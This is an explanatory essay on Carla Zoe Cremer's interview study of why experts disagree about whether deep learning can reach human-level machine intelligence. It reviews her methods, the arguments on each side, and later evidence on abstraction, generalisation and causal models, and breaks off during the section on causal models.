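# Carla Zoe Cremer's study of expert disagreement over deep learning

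## Why Cremer interviewed experts, and how the study was done

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer asked 25 experts what deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, could not do. By 2020 she worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The resulting paper, *Deep limitations?* (2021), lists 40 limitations the experts named. It also sets out five open scientific questions that hopeful and doubtful experts used to support opposite conclusions.

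Cremer defines deep learning as training many-layered artificial neural networks end to end by differentiable computation. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how a small change to any of those numbers would change the network's error, so a computer can repeatedly adjust them all to reduce that error. "End to end" means that training adjusts every layer between the raw input and the final answer, with no stage that people design by hand and training leaves unchanged.

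By 2019 deep learning had transformed image recognition, language processing and game play, and some researchers thought it might lead to machines with general intelligence. The companies trying to build such machines were taking different approaches. Cremer describes OpenAI as concentrating on scaling up existing methods with more computing power, and DeepMind as paying more attention to lessons from biology and to older symbolic approaches, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules. In the study, an optimist is someone who thinks deep learning is more likely to lead to human-level machines, and a pessimist is someone who thinks it is less likely. The terms don't refer to whether such machines would be good or bad.

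### The surveys Cremer was answering

Earlier research on expert opinion mostly used aggregated surveys, which ask many experts for dates or probabilities and report a combined figure, such as a mean or median. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported polls of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by around 2040 to 2050.

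Cremer argues mainly against a later poll, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In 2016 the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them (21%) responded. The team defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Each respondent gave either the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, or their probabilities of HLMI by three future dates. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, and people went on repeating the 45-year figure.

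The individual forecasts behind that average varied enormously. Some respondents were highly confident of HLMI within a decade, while others gave it only a 10% chance by the end of the century. In aggregate, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, added that the researchers did not seem to know how much they disagreed. More than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

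The answers also depended on how the questions were worded, according to *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller write-up of the same poll by AI Impacts, the research group that ran it. Respondents asked when there would be an even chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance of HLMI in 40 years gave a median of 30%. Other respondents were asked about particular occupations first, and then about when machines could do all occupations. Their median for an even chance was 90 years, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Cremer does not use these results, but they strengthen the case for finding out what people were thinking when they gave a number.

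Cremer's chief complaint about such polls is that they give figures without the experts' reasons. If one expert says ten years and another says a hundred, a reader who does not know their arguments cannot judge which is more likely to be right. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 paper that draws on the same 25 interviews, Cremer and Whittlestone add that the polls do not show what kinds of progress would change the experts' judgement, or what the experts already agree on. This is a little hard on Grace and colleagues, who did ask respondents how far they disagreed with the typical researcher and gave them a blank box to explain why. But their 2017 paper includes none of those explanations, and an online form gives no chance to follow up on a vague reply.

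Cremer also thinks the polls asked too narrow a group. Experts on machine learning are much easier to identify than people qualified to speak about the nature of intelligence, and a poll of machine-learning authors leaves out most of the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who study it. (Cremer grants that Müller and Bostrom polled a broader group, though it still leaned toward computer science.) Grace and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. They pointed to a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh in which the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, close to the 2057 that their own respondents gave. Machine-learning researchers were therefore probably not outliers within AI, but the answers from Walsh's AI experts and roboticists don't address Cremer's concern about excluding people outside the field.

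It is also unclear whether the respondents could forecast at all. Cremer writes that experts without training in forecasting tend to do it badly, even in their own field and especially over long periods. Grace and colleagues raised the same concern, citing a long-running study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They answered that long-term technical trends are often regular and that averaging forecasts helps. There is some evidence that training helps too. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of it improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments. That gain is modest, and it comes from questions that could be scored within a few years, so it is hard to say how much training would help with a date half a century away.

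In response, Cremer set out to map the disagreement without taking a side, and then to use the map to choose research that might resolve some of it. She asked no one for a numerical estimate and used HLMI only to start the discussion. She writes that whether and when deep learning will lead to HLMI are matters for "research, not forecasts". She also warns against using the interviews to estimate progress more than a few years ahead, since the meaning of "deep learning" will itself change. Surveys continued in the meantime. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports one from late 2019, in which machine-learning researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060.

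### Whom Cremer interviewed

Cremer chose interviewees by combining stratified sampling, which divides a population into groups and picks from each, with purposive sampling, which picks individuals for what they know rather than at random. The groups were based on discipline, rank, and whether people worked in industry or academia. Within each group, Cremer looked for people who had given a relevant talk, written related articles, or worked for an organisation that aimed to build or study HLMI. The reason for mixing disciplines is that cognitive scientists and neuroscientists examine biological intelligence, while parts of mathematics and philosophy deal with formal notions of it. Cremer included both industry and academia because people under different incentives might see the question differently.

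| Discipline | Interviewees | Some of their specialisms |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 8 | Language, interpretability, fairness, robotics, game play |
| Computer science (all in AI) | 7 | Safety, symbolic AI, causal representation, models of consciousness |
| Philosophy | 3 | Mind, causality, animal brains compared with machine learning |
| Cognitive psychology | 2 | Child development, concepts and rationality |
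| Mathematics | 2 | Optimisation, Bayesian inference, robustness |
| Computational neuroscience | 2 | Neural networks applied to theories of the brain |
| Engineering | 1 | AI and computation |

Seven of the interviewees were professors, nine were postdoctoral or senior academic researchers, and six were researchers at companies or institutes. The other three were PhD candidates, included because Cremer wanted junior people as well.

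Cremer criticizes other studies for asking mostly machine-learning researchers, but 15 of her own 25 interviewees work in machine learning or computer science. Seven are philosophers, psychologists or neuroscientists. That is considerably more than a list of conference authors would include, and enough to bring in arguments from outside the field, but too few to represent whole disciplines well. Cremer and Whittlestone classify the same people slightly differently, counting 14 in the two computing fields and one specialist in animal cognition.

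### The interviews

Cremer gave every interviewee the same topic, the limitations of deep learning with respect to HLMI. She avoided the looser term "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and wrote a new definition of HLMI as an algorithmic system, general or made up of specific parts, that collectively performs like average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than the one set by Grace and colleagues, who required machines to beat human workers at every task and do it more cheaply.

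No such tests for algorithms existed, and Cremer concedes that HLMI is for now "an ill-defined fiction". The defence is that a vague target left each expert free to choose which cognitive skills to judge deep learning on. As a result, their answers ranged from adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an input that fool a network) to conscious perception. But it also means that two experts who disagreed about the prospects for HLMI may have been picturing different machines.

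Cremer held semi-structured interviews, working from a guide of core questions but letting people explain themselves freely. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and were in English, with nobody else in the room. Cremer asked interviewees, among other things, what they believed deep learning would never be able to do, whether image recognition shows that neural networks understand concepts, why nobody can yet automate the writing of a scientific paper's discussion section, and what limitations other people seemed not to notice.

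Cremer fitted the questions to each person, so a philosopher did not have to talk about adversarial attacks, nor a machine-learning researcher about how children develop. In *Artificial Canaries* (2024, a reprint of a 2021 article), Cremer and Whittlestone explain that asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day draws on their expertise, while asking them for the milestones on the way to HLMI does not. This is probably the best argument for the whole approach, and it has force even for readers who think well of surveys.

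Cremer tried to keep the focus on the arguments when presenting the results. Interviewees are identified only by labels such as P8, so that a famous name cannot lend weight to a claim. Cremer cited no supporting literature for individual arguments, because a long list of references might make one argument look stronger than another. Cremer also kept each expert's own terminology, even where two terms may describe the same problem, and did not judge who is right.

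### From transcripts to origins of disagreement

Cremer compiled the 40 limitations by briefly paraphrasing those that interviewees had explicitly named. Finding the sources of their disagreement took more interpretation. For this, Cremer used inductive content analysis, in which the researcher starts without a theory and derives categories from the text. The analysis covered both what people literally said and what their words implied. Any theory, justification, open question, experiment or study that recurred across interviews could be a theme.

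Cremer read the transcripts with several questions in mind for each candidate theme. The paper's example is abstraction, which roughly means forming a general idea from particular cases. Cremer asked whether the interviewee used the word, whether the argument leaned toward pessimism or optimism, and whether the passage supported or undermined the hypothesis that the two sides disagree over abstraction.

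Cremer counted a theme as an origin of disagreement when optimistic and pessimistic arguments both used it to support opposing positions. Abstraction is one example: pessimists argue that artificial neural networks do not abstract and therefore have limits, while optimists argue that they do and therefore have potential. The other four origins are generalisation, explanatory causal models, the emergence of planning, and learning by intervening in the world. A difficulty that only pessimists raised would stay on the list of limitations, however serious it was. Cremer describes the five origins as a subset of the real sources of dispute.

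Cremer's rule does not establish that these five questions are cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side. Sabien's essay *Double Crux*, which describes a technique for working through disagreements, sets a demanding standard for a shared crux. For B to be a shared crux of a disagreement about A, both people must accept that A is true if B is true, and that A is false if B is false. Cremer's rule requires only that both sides cite B in support of their views on A. A pessimist might cite poor abstraction, see convincing proof that networks abstract well, and remain a pessimist for other reasons. The origins are good places to look for cruxes, but someone would have to go back to the experts to find out which ones qualify.

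### Weaknesses of the design

Cremer alone conducted the interviews, took the notes and did the coding. Applying the rule requires judgement at every step, including whether a passage is optimistic and whether two people are talking about the same thing, and there was no second coder to catch mistakes. By contrast, when AI Impacts sorted written answers from the 2016 poll into categories, one person did the sorting and another checked it. Cremer calls the list of origins subjective and invites others to add to it. More worryingly, Cremer acknowledges that experts may have used "abstraction" and "generalisation" in different senses. If an optimist and a pessimist mean different things by abstraction, it will still count as an origin under the rule, even though part of their apparent scientific dispute is over the meaning of the word. Cremer suggests that later researchers define the terms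 first.

The sample was also mostly white and male (23 of 25), which Cremer attributes to the prevalence of men in computer science and in senior academic posts. Several women but no men declined to take part. Most of the interviewees lived in London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley. Cremer preferred people who were nearby, since the meetings took place at offices and conferences, and people who already knew the idea of HLMI, some of whom earlier interviewees had recommended. Choosing people who knew the idea was sensible, because someone new to it might have spent most of the hour-long interview on the definition. But these preferences favoured people who were already part of a particular conversation in a few cities. Geography may matter here, because in the 2016 poll the region of a researcher's first degree made a difference of 44 years to when they expected HLMI, while neither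 seniority nor citation count predicted their answer. A study confined largely to England and California is poorly suited to explaining that difference.

The counts also don't measure how common each view is among experts. Cremer wanted a variety of arguments and says that her sample does not represent the distribution of expert opinion. A limitation needed only one mention to be listed, and some entries overlap, so the 40 entries are not a count of the obstacles facing deep learning. Cremer and Whittlestone later recommended using interviews to draw up such a list, then surveying a much broader group to see which items experts widely accept.

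## What optimists and pessimists argued

Everyone Cremer interviewed thought deep learning was useful, and few took a definite stance on whether it would lead to HLMI. They differed mainly in how likely they thought the various paths to HLMI were, which depended on how many limitations they saw and how hard they thought these would be to overcome. They also disagreed about what counted as deep learning. People on both sides believed their own view better accounted for how little anyone knows about intelligence.

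P8, one of the more optimistic interviewees, argued that on some plausible pictures of how AI will develop, there is an even chance of engineering HLMI within ten years, so anyone who puts the chance at 0.1% has "insufficient model uncertainty". If a person gives those pictures a combined weight of *w*, their overall probability must be at least 0.5 × *w*, so an answer of 0.1% implies a weight of at most 0.2%. That is a lot of confidence for someone who also says that long-term progress is highly uncertain. Still, the argument only rules out very low numbers. It is no reason to prefer 50% to 5%, and a pessimist could use it against an optimist who is nearly sure that nothing is missing.

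### The optimists' case

Optimists were impressed that networks find useful representations by themselves. A representation is an internal pattern of numbers that stands for something in the input, such as an edge in a photograph or the topic of a sentence. In many older systems, human experts decided which features mattered. Optimists credited deep learning's success and potential to its ability to work without such preconceptions. If they are right, researchers can apply the same method to a new field without first understanding that field.

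Optimists also stressed how much progress had come from adding data and computing power, and warned against underestimating what more of both would bring. They thought skills that today's networks lack, such as reasoning and planning, might emerge just from making the networks larger.

Optimists found it plausible that researchers had already made all the foundational discoveries. "I think existing techniques would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute," P8 said, presumably meaning roughly the computation needed to replay the evolution of intelligence. P8's more practical scenario involved some good ideas, much more computing power and otherwise "business as usual". P21 said it might be enough, for example, to combine existing network designs, apply them to graph structures, and train them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that they learn to represent programs.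 P21 thought "that kind of incremental progress" would lead to superintelligence.

Optimists believed that trial and error could bring rapid progress without a good theory of why deep learning works. Evolution is an encouraging precedent, since it produced human intelligence without a theory, though it took a very long time.

### The pessimists' case

Pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that researchers might need a different paradigm to find them. They often drew on what they knew of animal intelligence, and they said networks lacked skills including generalisation, language and reasoning. P23 called the belief that success would continue "blind faith unsupported by facts", and said that anyone who had studied cognition or language would recognise many things deep learning wasn't doing.

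The pessimists gave little weight to past success because the field might have picked its easiest problems first. "My hunch is that deep learning isn't going anywhere," said P10. P10 granted that it has very good solutions where the task is fairly well defined and there is plenty of computing power and labelled data (examples paired with the right answer), but argued that many of the tasks people care about don't meet these conditions.

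Pessimists considered scaling an infeasible or inefficient solution. They said deep learning needs disproportionately more data for each new feature it has to handle. Suppose a vision system must handle ten viewpoints, ten kinds of lighting and ten backgrounds. That makes 1,000 combinations, and adding another feature with ten variations makes 10,000. A network doesn't need to see every combination if it generalises well, but it may need to see a large share of them if it doesn't.

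Pessimists also doubted that trial and error could guide researchers toward a goal as ill-defined as HLMI. P2 joked that people who believe they can build a solution "even if you don't know what the problem is" probably think they can do AI. Ali Rahimi of Google made a similar complaint in a lecture, saying that machine learning had become "a kind of alchemy", the magazine Horizons reported. Some pessimists added that poor benchmarks and unpublished negative results could slow the field, because researchers would struggle to tell what was working.

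The two sides were partly addressing different questions about scale. P8's claim is about what existing techniques could do with an almost unlimited budget, and a pessimist can accept it while insisting that nobody will ever have that budget. The two sides actually disagree about how much computing power is enough and whether a new idea would reduce that amount.

The vague boundary of deep learning caused a similar problem. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, a well-known statement of the pessimistic case, Marcus (2018) cited doubts from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Hinton had said in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust a network's numbers. Yet in 2021 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, joint winners of computing's Turing Award, argued that neural networks would overcome their shortcomings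 without help from symbolic AI, according to The Next Web's *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* (2021). Hinton's two views are consistent if the new methods still use neural networks. Whether he counts as an optimist about deep learning depends on how much the methods can change and still count as deep learning.

### The 40 limitations

Cremer and Whittlestone later restated the limitations the interviewees had named as 34 abilities that deep learning did not yet have. Here are ten of them, with examples added.

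| Limitation | Ability that deep learning lacked | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Detecting causal relations in data and generalising from them | Knowing that rain brings out umbrellas and not the reverse |
| Grammar | Constructing and decomposing sentences by correct rules | Finding the subject of "The keys to the cabinet are missing" |
| Variable binding | Attaching symbols to learned representations so that they can be reused | Treating *x* in "*x* is taller than *y*" as a slot for any person |
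| Continual learning | Learning continuously as new data arrive | Picking up a second language while keeping the first |
| Mathematical reasoning | Finding and developing proofs, and following deductions | Proving that there is no largest prime number |
| Object permanence | Representing objects as still there when out of sight | Expecting a ball that rolls behind a sofa to come out again |
| Positing unobservables | Accounting for things that cannot be observed | Explaining someone's movements by what they intend |
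| Metric identification | Choosing a measure of success that captures the real task | Scoring a cleaning robot on how clean the room is, since it could spill dirt to collect more |
| Interpretability | Letting people understand a network's workings well enough to change them | Finding and fixing the cause of a particular mistake |
| Conscious perception | Experiencing the world from a first-person perspective | Feeling pain, as opposed to registering damage |

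These entries differ in kind. Interpretability is about what people can understand, and a network could in principle be very capable without it. Conscious perception is a philosophical problem with no agreed test, while adversarial attacks, which interviewees also named, are easy to demonstrate. The Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning*, for example, describes how an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda makes a network classify it as a gibbon.

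Some entries overlap. Cremer and Whittlestone point out, for example, that variable binding is close to learning abstract representations, and that applying what one has learned in a new domain is close to reasoning by analogy. Some of the problems concern AI in general more than deep learning specifically. The interviewees knew that researchers were already working on many of them, but thought the solutions so far weren't good enough.

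Grammar was already a debatable choice. In January 2020, around the time of the last interviews, MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language* reported that machines could generate convincing passages on demand. But the article also questioned how much the machines understood, so a pessimist could still say that they were imitating grammatical sentences without having learned the rules.

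Optimists and pessimists could agree that deep learning had a limitation and still draw different conclusions from it. Pessimists thought a new insight was needed to overcome it, while optimists thought either that deep learning would overcome it or that intelligence didn't require the missing ability. Cremer's five origins of disagreement are open questions that help explain why their conclusions differed.

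### Abstraction

*Deep limitations?* asks whether current artificial neural networks form abstract representations effectively. The concept of a sibling, for example, is abstract because two people are siblings if they share a parent, whatever they look like. Researchers also want representations to be "disentangled", meaning that separate parts stand for separate properties, such as an object's colour and its shape. A system can then recombine these properties to recognise a blue banana the first time it sees one.

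Optimists pointed to the useful representations that networks learn from raw data, while pessimists thought that networks still lacked abstract, disentangled ones. A review of object recognition by Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) partly supports each side. They write that networks label objects as well as people do, which seems to require some abstraction, but that the networks remain largely "tethered to sensory input". People, by contrast, represent an object as a whole even when something hides part of it.

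Much depends on what counts as abstracting "effectively", since a network might abstract well enough to sort photographs but not well enough to reason about families. Cremer proposes developing ways to measure how abstract a network's concepts are, then testing whether they become more abstract with more computing power. This would be a fair test of the optimists' hopes for scale, because a steep rise would count against the pessimists and no rise would count against the optimists.

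### Generalisation

Cremer asks whether the ability of networks to generalise should "inspire optimism about deep learning". A network generalises when it does well on cases it has not seen before. Researchers usually check this by testing the network on data they held back during training.

Optimists were often impressed, with good reason, when networks did well on examples held back from training. A large network could in principle memorise its training examples and be useless on anything else, so success on new examples shows that it has learned something more general. Pessimists counted generalising among the skills that deep learning lacked. The usual test is mild, because the held-back data normally come from the same source as the training data and share their quirks.

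*Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, an article in The Gradient, describes a test in which vision researchers used computer-generated scenes to vary the viewing angle of a sofa. A standard object detector's average precision, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the angle. The article suggests that the training data may have favoured certain viewpoints. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes the broader problem of "shortcut learning", in which a system learns statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. The system can pass every test in which those associations hold, then fail when they don't.

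Optimists and pessimists could both be right, because networks may generalise well to familiar kinds of data and badly to unfamiliar ones. Cremer therefore suggests that researchers define which levels and types of generalisation would resemble the human ability.

### Explanatory causal models

Cremer's third origin of disagreement is whether it is necessary, possible and feasible to use deep learning to build compressed, causal, explanatory models of the environment, of the kind Lake and colleagues described in 2017. A compressed model covers many cases with a few principles. A causal model shows what causes what, so its user can work out what would happen if something changed.

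A hypothetical example shows why this is harder than prediction. A hospital has 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and its doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe cases but only 20 of the mild ones.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Everyone | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

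The drug helps both groups, but a network trained only on who took it and who recovered will associate it with worse results. The network learns P(recovery | drug) = 0.58. The doctors want P(recovery | do(drug)), the recovery rate if they gave the drug to everybody. That rate is the average of 50% and 90%, or 0.70, compared with 0.60 if they gave it to nobody. Recording how ill each patient was would fix the problem here, but only because severity is what distorts the comparison, and nobody can work out which facts to record from the recovery figures alone.

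The pessimists' argument was common in print at the time. *The many faces of deep learning* (2019) summarises the criticism that deep learning is just "fancy curve fitting", because it models associations between inputs and outputs. A mathematical result, the causal hierarchy theorem, supports this argument. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that the theorem implies that models of associations cannot in general answer questions about interventions ("What if we give the drug?") or counterfactuals ("Would this patient have recovered without it?").

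Optimists could reply that deep learning will come to build causal models, which the theorem doesn't rule out for a system that also acts on the world or starts with causal assumptions, or that much of intelligence doesn't need such models. These replies correspond to "possible" and "necessary" in Cremer's question. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) makes a limited version of the second point: the theoretical restriction would not affect most prediction and diagnosis, only areas in which reasoning about interventions or counterfactuals is essential. The restriction would therefore matter less for labelling X-rays than for HLMI, since many economically relevant tasks involve deciding what to do.

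Cremer proposes that researchers should agree on which prediction would show that a network had built a causal model. Otherwise, optimists can cite any success as evidence of such a model, while pessimists can attribute it to curve fitting.

### Emergence of planning

One open question is whether sufficiently complex environments will be enough for deep learning algorithms to develop hierarchical, long-term reasoning and planning. A hierarchical plan divides a goal into smaller ones, as when someone organising a conference first books a venue and later decides which door the caterers will use. If planning emerges by itself, researchers won't have to work out how to build it in.

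The video game Breakout illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a program understands what it is doing. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Google DeepMind trained a program to play by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that earn reward. After 240 minutes of training, the program was digging a tunnel through the wall, a very effective strategy because the ball can then bounce around behind the bricks. This looks like planning, but TechTalks' *The limits and challenges of deep learning* (2018), drawing on Marcus, argues that the program does not know what a tunnel or a wall is and has merely found by trial and error which way of playing earns the most points.

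Optimists in the study thought that planning might emerge from scaling, while pessimists rarely believed that more data and computing power alone would produce new skills. Outside the study, *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet calling the algorithms of 2017 "terrible at planning". Chollet contrasted them with people, who can plan over very long periods and learn from very few examples. An optimist could agree with Chollet about the 2017 algorithms and still expect planning to emerge later.

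The phrase "sufficiently complex" makes the optimistic hypothesis hard to refute, because if planning fails to appear, the environment may have been too simple. Cremer partly addresses this problem by suggesting tests that distinguish planning from learned rules of thumb, and games that a player can win only by higher-order reasoning and planning. If a network failed at such a game after extensive training, optimists would at least have to say how much more complexity they thought was needed.

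### Intervention

Cremer's last question is whether deep learning will support, and require, learning by intervening in a complex, real environment. Intervening means changing something and seeing what happens, as a toddler does by pushing a cup off a table. In the hospital example, doctors could intervene by giving the drug to randomly chosen patients. Severely ill patients would then be equally common among those who took the drug and those who didn't, and the recovery rates would be about 70% and 60%. Even a system that only learns associations would get the right answer from this data, so a pessimist about causal models may become less pessimistic if deep learning can run its own experiments.

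Whether intelligence requires intervention is a separate question from whether deep learning can support it. An optimist may think that networks can learn enough from recorded data without intervening, or that they will have to intervene and can. A pessimist thinks that intelligence requires intervention and that deep learning can't manage it. Reinforcement learning already lets networks learn by acting, but much of its success has been in games, which a program can play millions of times quickly and safely. Real environments are slower, and some mistakes in them are irreversible. Learning all the relevant experience from a simulation could avoid these problems, but interviewees named this among the limitations.

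*The many faces of deep learning* argues that efficient learning systems will probably have to go beyond passive observation. A later paper, *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), argues that the diversity of a model's training data limits how general the model can be, and that researchers had put too little effort into how they collect or create that data. The limit also applies to reinforcement learning, because an agent exploring a simulator can discover only what the simulator contains. This argument gives pessimists a reason to doubt that scaling up on a fixed dataset will be enough, but it is also compatible with optimism, since much the same networks might succeed with better data.

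### Turning the disagreement into research

Cremer thinks that these disputes arise because the evidence is incomplete and reasonable people extrapolate from it differently. Her research agenda for resolving some of them has six parts:

1. Define the key terms in each origin of disagreement.
2. Break each origin down into research questions that are feasible to study.
3. Collect the optimists' and pessimists' hypotheses.
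4. Specify experiments that could falsify one side's hypothesis or the other's.
5. Create benchmarks and competitions so that researchers coordinate their experiments.
6. Run the experiments and reject the hypotheses that fail.

Cremer wants psychologists, philosophers and specialists in animal cognition to take part as well as computer scientists. She doesn't expect total agreement, because some of the disagreements come from different views of what intelligence is and what it must be able to do.

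Cremer also suggests a collaboration in which pessimists set tasks that, if solved, would make them more optimistic, and optimists try to solve them with deep learning. Pessimists would then be committed to what would change their minds, which they were not in the interviews. They would have to choose the tasks carefully, because a network might solve one by a shortcut and leave them unconvinced. The arrangement is easier on optimists, who can respond to any failure by asking for a bigger network. To make it fair, optimists should have to say beforehand how much data and computing power they need, and how far a failure at that scale would lower their expectations.

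## How the study was received, and what AI systems have shown since

*Deep limitations?* attracted modest attention. The liveliest discussion was in 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, after a user posted a link to the paper. The user was fairly confident that abstraction, generalisation and causal models would not be major problems for deep learning, but thought planning and intervention seemed harder because the right data would be hard to get. The user accepted that a complex enough environment would in principle produce planning, but thought it might have to be far more complex than any researchers then had in mind.

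Other readers disagreed in much the same way as the interviewees. One doubted that networks could generalise much beyond their training data. This reader pointed to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which had learned to add but failed on large numbers. Another wrote that deep learning alone would never build causal models or plan, because it produces only "fancy regressions".

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had published an essay on the scaling hypothesis, objected that the interviews predated GPT-3 and several other advances. Gwern called some of the quotations "endearingly obsolete" and teased P21 for mentioning convolutions, an older network design, but granted that P21 had been right about training on code from GitHub. Gwern also guessed that the pessimists would now say the same things "even more loudly and angrily".

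Cremer replied that the experts had been neither loud nor angry. She had written the paper to get readers to engage with the position they did not hold, and thought a careful reader should come away less certain. She said that no position rested on only a few papers, so a year's progress would not make one side's case clearly stronger than the other's. She added that both sides relied partly on worldviews that nobody could yet falsify.

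This is a fair answer to anyone who thought GPT-3 had settled the matter, but it becomes a weaker defence as the years pass. If a view survives every new result because parts of it are unfalsifiable, its survival is not evidence that it is true. Cremer's own research agenda depends on getting each side to say what would prove it wrong.

The Alignment Newsletter, which summarised research on AI safety, was more neutral. It contrasted the optimists' emphasis on scale with the pessimists' emphasis on new insights, and described the five questions as promising places to resolve the disagreement.

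Academic writers have mostly cited the paper in passing. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, quote the five questions and call them "wide-open". They add a sixth, on sample efficiency, which asks whether deep learning will be able to learn from a few examples, as people do. This is a reasonable addition, since pessimists in the study complained about how much data deep learning needs, but none of Cremer's five questions is about it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote only Cremer's remark that disagreement provides a "road map" for progress. Neither passage discusses her methods, and published criticism of the study seems scarce.

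### The listed limitations

In 2023 another LessWrong commenter repeated the criticism that the study was out of date, writing that AI had "smashed through" most of the barriers on Cremer's list. The commenter's example was grammar, whose place on the list was already debatable when the interviews ended.

Mathematical reasoning is a better test, because interviewees doubted that deep learning could find and develop proofs. In November 2026 people working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It also mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An AI system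 could not have memorised a proof that nobody had yet written. These results test the limitation much as interviewees stated it, and they clearly support the optimists.

Other limitations on the list are harder to call solved. For example, there is still no agreed test for conscious perception, and researchers understand little of what happens inside large networks. Whether the five underlying questions have answers also matters more than how many of the 40 limitations have been overcome.

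### Evidence on abstraction

Cremer asks whether networks form abstract representations effectively. The mathematical results are evidence that they do, because proving new theorems requires handling very abstract objects. Leech and colleagues had already taken this view in a 2024 update to their review. They judged that researchers had disconfirmed the "stochastic parrot" hypothesis, which holds that language models learn only superficial correlations and have no stable representations of the world.

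Evidence from inside the networks is more contested. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire published a blog post arguing that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the main example. Cammarata re-examined a neuron (a single unit of a network) in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cars and cats. Researchers had often taken such neurons as a sign that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Cammarata argued that this one responded to a V shape that cars and cats share.

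Chris Potts of Stanford University replied that the post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also sceptical. He estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, Newsroom America reports.

Even if Cammarata is right, the example only weakly supports optimism about abstraction. A V shape is more general than a cat, but it is still a visual pattern, and the pessimists' complaint was that networks stay too close to their input. Being readable is also different from being abstract. A network could spread the concept of a sibling over thousands of neurons in a way nobody can decipher, or have readable neurons that detect only shapes. The post is more relevant to interpretability, another entry on Cremer's list. Inception v1 is older than the interviews, so an expert could in principle have made the same discovery in 2019.

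### Evidence on generalisation

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote new questions, so that models could not have seen the answers, and built 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. They gave the prompts to 18 models several times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. But for some of the weaker models, the gap between occasional and consistent success was as large as 80 percentage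 points. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text.

These figures make the models look worse than a random set of easy questions would. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd.

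The result supports both optimists and pessimists, because the models can nearly always do the task but sometimes fail on a variant that a person would hardly notice was different. It does not show how networks cope with unfamiliar kinds of data, since steaming mugs and neon signs are ordinary subjects. Leech and colleagues come closer to that issue, reporting that performance on most tasks fell by 20 to 60% when researchers constructed problems that were not in the models' training data. Those figures describe language models from 2023, however, and the proofs of 2026 suggest that the best systems now depend less on recall, at least in mathematics.

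Cremer asked whether the ability to generalise "should" inspire optimism. Scores can't settle that without a standard for how much generalisation is enough, which she asked researchers to define. Consistency across close variants is a sensible standard for deciding whether to rely on a model at work, but it is less useful for judging whether deep learning can lead to HLMI, because average adults make careless mistakes too.

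### Evidence on causal models

A direct test of Cremer's third question would show whether a network had learned the law behind its data. For instance, researchers could train a network on the movements of planets, then have it predict what would happen if a planet were twice as heavy. It would predict correctly if it had learned the law of gravity, but would probably fail if it had learned only the usual shapes of orbits.

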